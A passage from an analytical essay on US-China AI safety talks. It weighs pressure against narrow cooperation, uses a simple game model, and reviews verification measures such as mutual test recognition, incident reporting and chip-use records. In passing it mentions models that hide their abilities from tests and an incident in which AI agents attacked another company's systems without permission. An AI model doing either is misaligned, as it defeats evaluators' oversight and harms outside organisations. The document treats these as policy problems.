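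Neither government agreed at any of these meetings to slow the development of AI. They agreed to talk, to warn each other, and to keep people involved in some decisions, all of which they could do while still racing each other.

### The case against expecting good faith

McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and that cooperation will eventually be necessary. But he thinks Chinese leaders act mainly out of fear of falling further behind and treat safety talks as a way to get chips. His main evidence is what happened in Geneva.

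He also cites China's record on arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. Nine months later they signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have not been through a similar crisis.

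McGuire therefore wants the US to combine a dialogue strictly about safety with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to as much as 24. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries and comply with them. Anthropic made a related argument in May 2026, in a set of scenarios for 2028. It considered successful engagement with China on safety most likely if the US kept its advantage in computing power.

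The plan has some historical support, because the US had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban. But in the game, a country 24 months ahead has more to gain from racing, so the US would have less reason to accept limits just as China had more. The pressure would also confirm the suspicion that safety is another name for containment. The plan also overestimates what China will do to get American chips. DigiChina's contributors report that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and that Chinese officials were holding up the purchases, partly for fear of depending on the US.

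Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, think China's engagement on AI governance may be more performance than substance, and that it wins China prestige and markets in developing countries either way. They recommend that the US take part to compete. On this view, Chinese statements about safety are even weaker evidence of restraint than the 60% signature above, because a country that was racing would want to make them.

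### The case for narrow cooperation

Like McGuire, Singer rejects trading chips for safety promises and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. He differs from McGuire in thinking that China has changed since 2024. Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's. The US and Chinese governments could therefore have the technical conversation that failed in Geneva.

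Singer would have the two countries start by sharing how they test models. Each could explain how it organises the teams that try to make a model misbehave, which would help the other's developers fix problems without giving up a lead. He would exclude prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data and specialised knowledge of fields such as biology. The proposal doesn't require either country to limit its AI development, so China could accept it without agreeing to be second.

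The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks*, a podcast with Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, also looks for practical areas where the two countries could cooperate while they continue to compete. It raises the difficulty of keeping talks about risk separate from the fight over technology and export controls. The talks did not stay separate in 2024, and in 2026 they were on the same summit agendas as tariffs, rare earths and soybeans, which makes it tempting to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

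Thorbecke sets a suitably low standard for success. She thinks trust is unrealistic, but that each side could learn enough about what the other fears and is doing to stop assuming the worst. She also points to the unofficial meetings of experts, about a dozen since 2023. The scientists' dialogues can't bind anyone, but they can make each government's estimate of the other more accurate, which is probably the best reason to hold them. In the game, a more accurate estimate helps only if the other side is inclined to restrain itself.

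Chan's comparison with climate change suggests how Chinese attitudes might shift further. China joined the UN's scientific panel on climate at its founding in 1988 but resisted binding limits for many years. In 2007 President Hu Jintao said that rich countries should cut their emissions first and that development was the priority for everyone else. Some Chinese commentators called the subject a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Attitudes changed largely because of Chinese research. Twelve government agencies spent four years on an assessment, published in 2006, which found that a warmer climate was already damaging China's ecosystems and food supply.

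The AI equivalent would be a Chinese study of Chinese models that found dangers to the country's hospitals and power stations. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory could write one, and officials would have much less reason to suspect a foreign trap. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the response. China could respond to climate change by building solar panels and electric cars, which also made it the world's largest producer of both and reduced its dependence on imported oil. A company that delays a model has nothing to sell instead. Climate policy also took about twenty years to change.

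### Measures that each side could check

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with a dispute from early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The American and Soviet positions differed only on how many inspections each country would allow on its territory each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the US wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the ban they signed that summer did not cover underground tests. It covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory.

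With inspections, leaders can need less fear of AI to choose restraint. Suppose leaders again value racing alone at 5, and there is an even chance that inspectors catch a country racing in secret early enough for its rival to start racing too, in which case both countries get 2. On average, racing alone is now worth 3.5 and restraining alone is worth 1. Restraint again becomes the better choice when the chance that the rival will restrain is above two thirds, although nobody has become more afraid of AI. If leaders are also afraid, so that undetected racing is worth 3, that threshold falls to 40%. An even chance that the rival will restrain is then enough, even without a signed agreement.

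Experts disagree about how far limits on AI development could be verified, and the answer seems to depend on the type of limit. McGuire says any agreement to limit China's AI would be "impossible to verify". Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Leicht and Singer say that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

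| Measure | How the other side could check it | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising each other's tests | Run the same test on the same model | Unreleased models, and models that hide their abilities |
| Reporting incidents | Compare reports with what victims disclose | Incidents that stay inside one laboratory |
| Delaying risky releases | Note when a model becomes available | Use by the developer or the army in the meantime |
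| Limiting computing power for training | Count chips and inspect records of their use | Hidden or rented chips, and more efficient methods |
| Requiring human approval for AI research by AI | Place evaluators inside the company | Nearly everything, if there are no evaluators |

Mutual recognition of tests is the measure closest to being ready. A laboratory in each country would run an agreed test and accept the other's result after repeating a sample of the test. China's open-weight models make this easier because American testers can download them without asking permission. Chinese testers can't download the best American models, so the US would have to offer some access. Tests can show that a released model has a dangerous ability, but not that a company has stopped building a more dangerous one.

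Incident reporting requires a shared definition of an incident, and each government would want to hide embarrassing incidents. Those with an outside victim are the most likely to become public. Thorbecke reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has wondered what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. An agreement could require developers to file a report within, say, three days whenever one of their AI systems enters another organisation's computers without permission. The victim's account could be used to check whether the developer had complied.

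Computing power is the most promising target for an agreement that limits development, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make and which use a great deal of electricity. Counting chips would show what a country could train but not what it was training. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this by having chips regularly save a small record of the model they were working on. Inspectors would examine the records from a random sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a training history that matched the records, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check that history.

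Such a scheme would have to cover data centres abroad, since Chinese companies rent computing power there. It would be less useful against better methods that need fewer chips. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) therefore discusses tools a country can use on its own, such as intelligence gathering, together with tools that need the other country's consent.

Embedded evaluators could see much more, including whether AI agents were running a company's research. But it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving Chinese inspectors an employee's access, or DeepSeek giving it to Americans. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and let the two groups compare methods and some findings. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) similarly proposes starting with an exchange between experts on verification, and recommends doing the technical work now even if an agreement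 looks unlikely. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests, five years before the partial ban and 38 years before the complete one.
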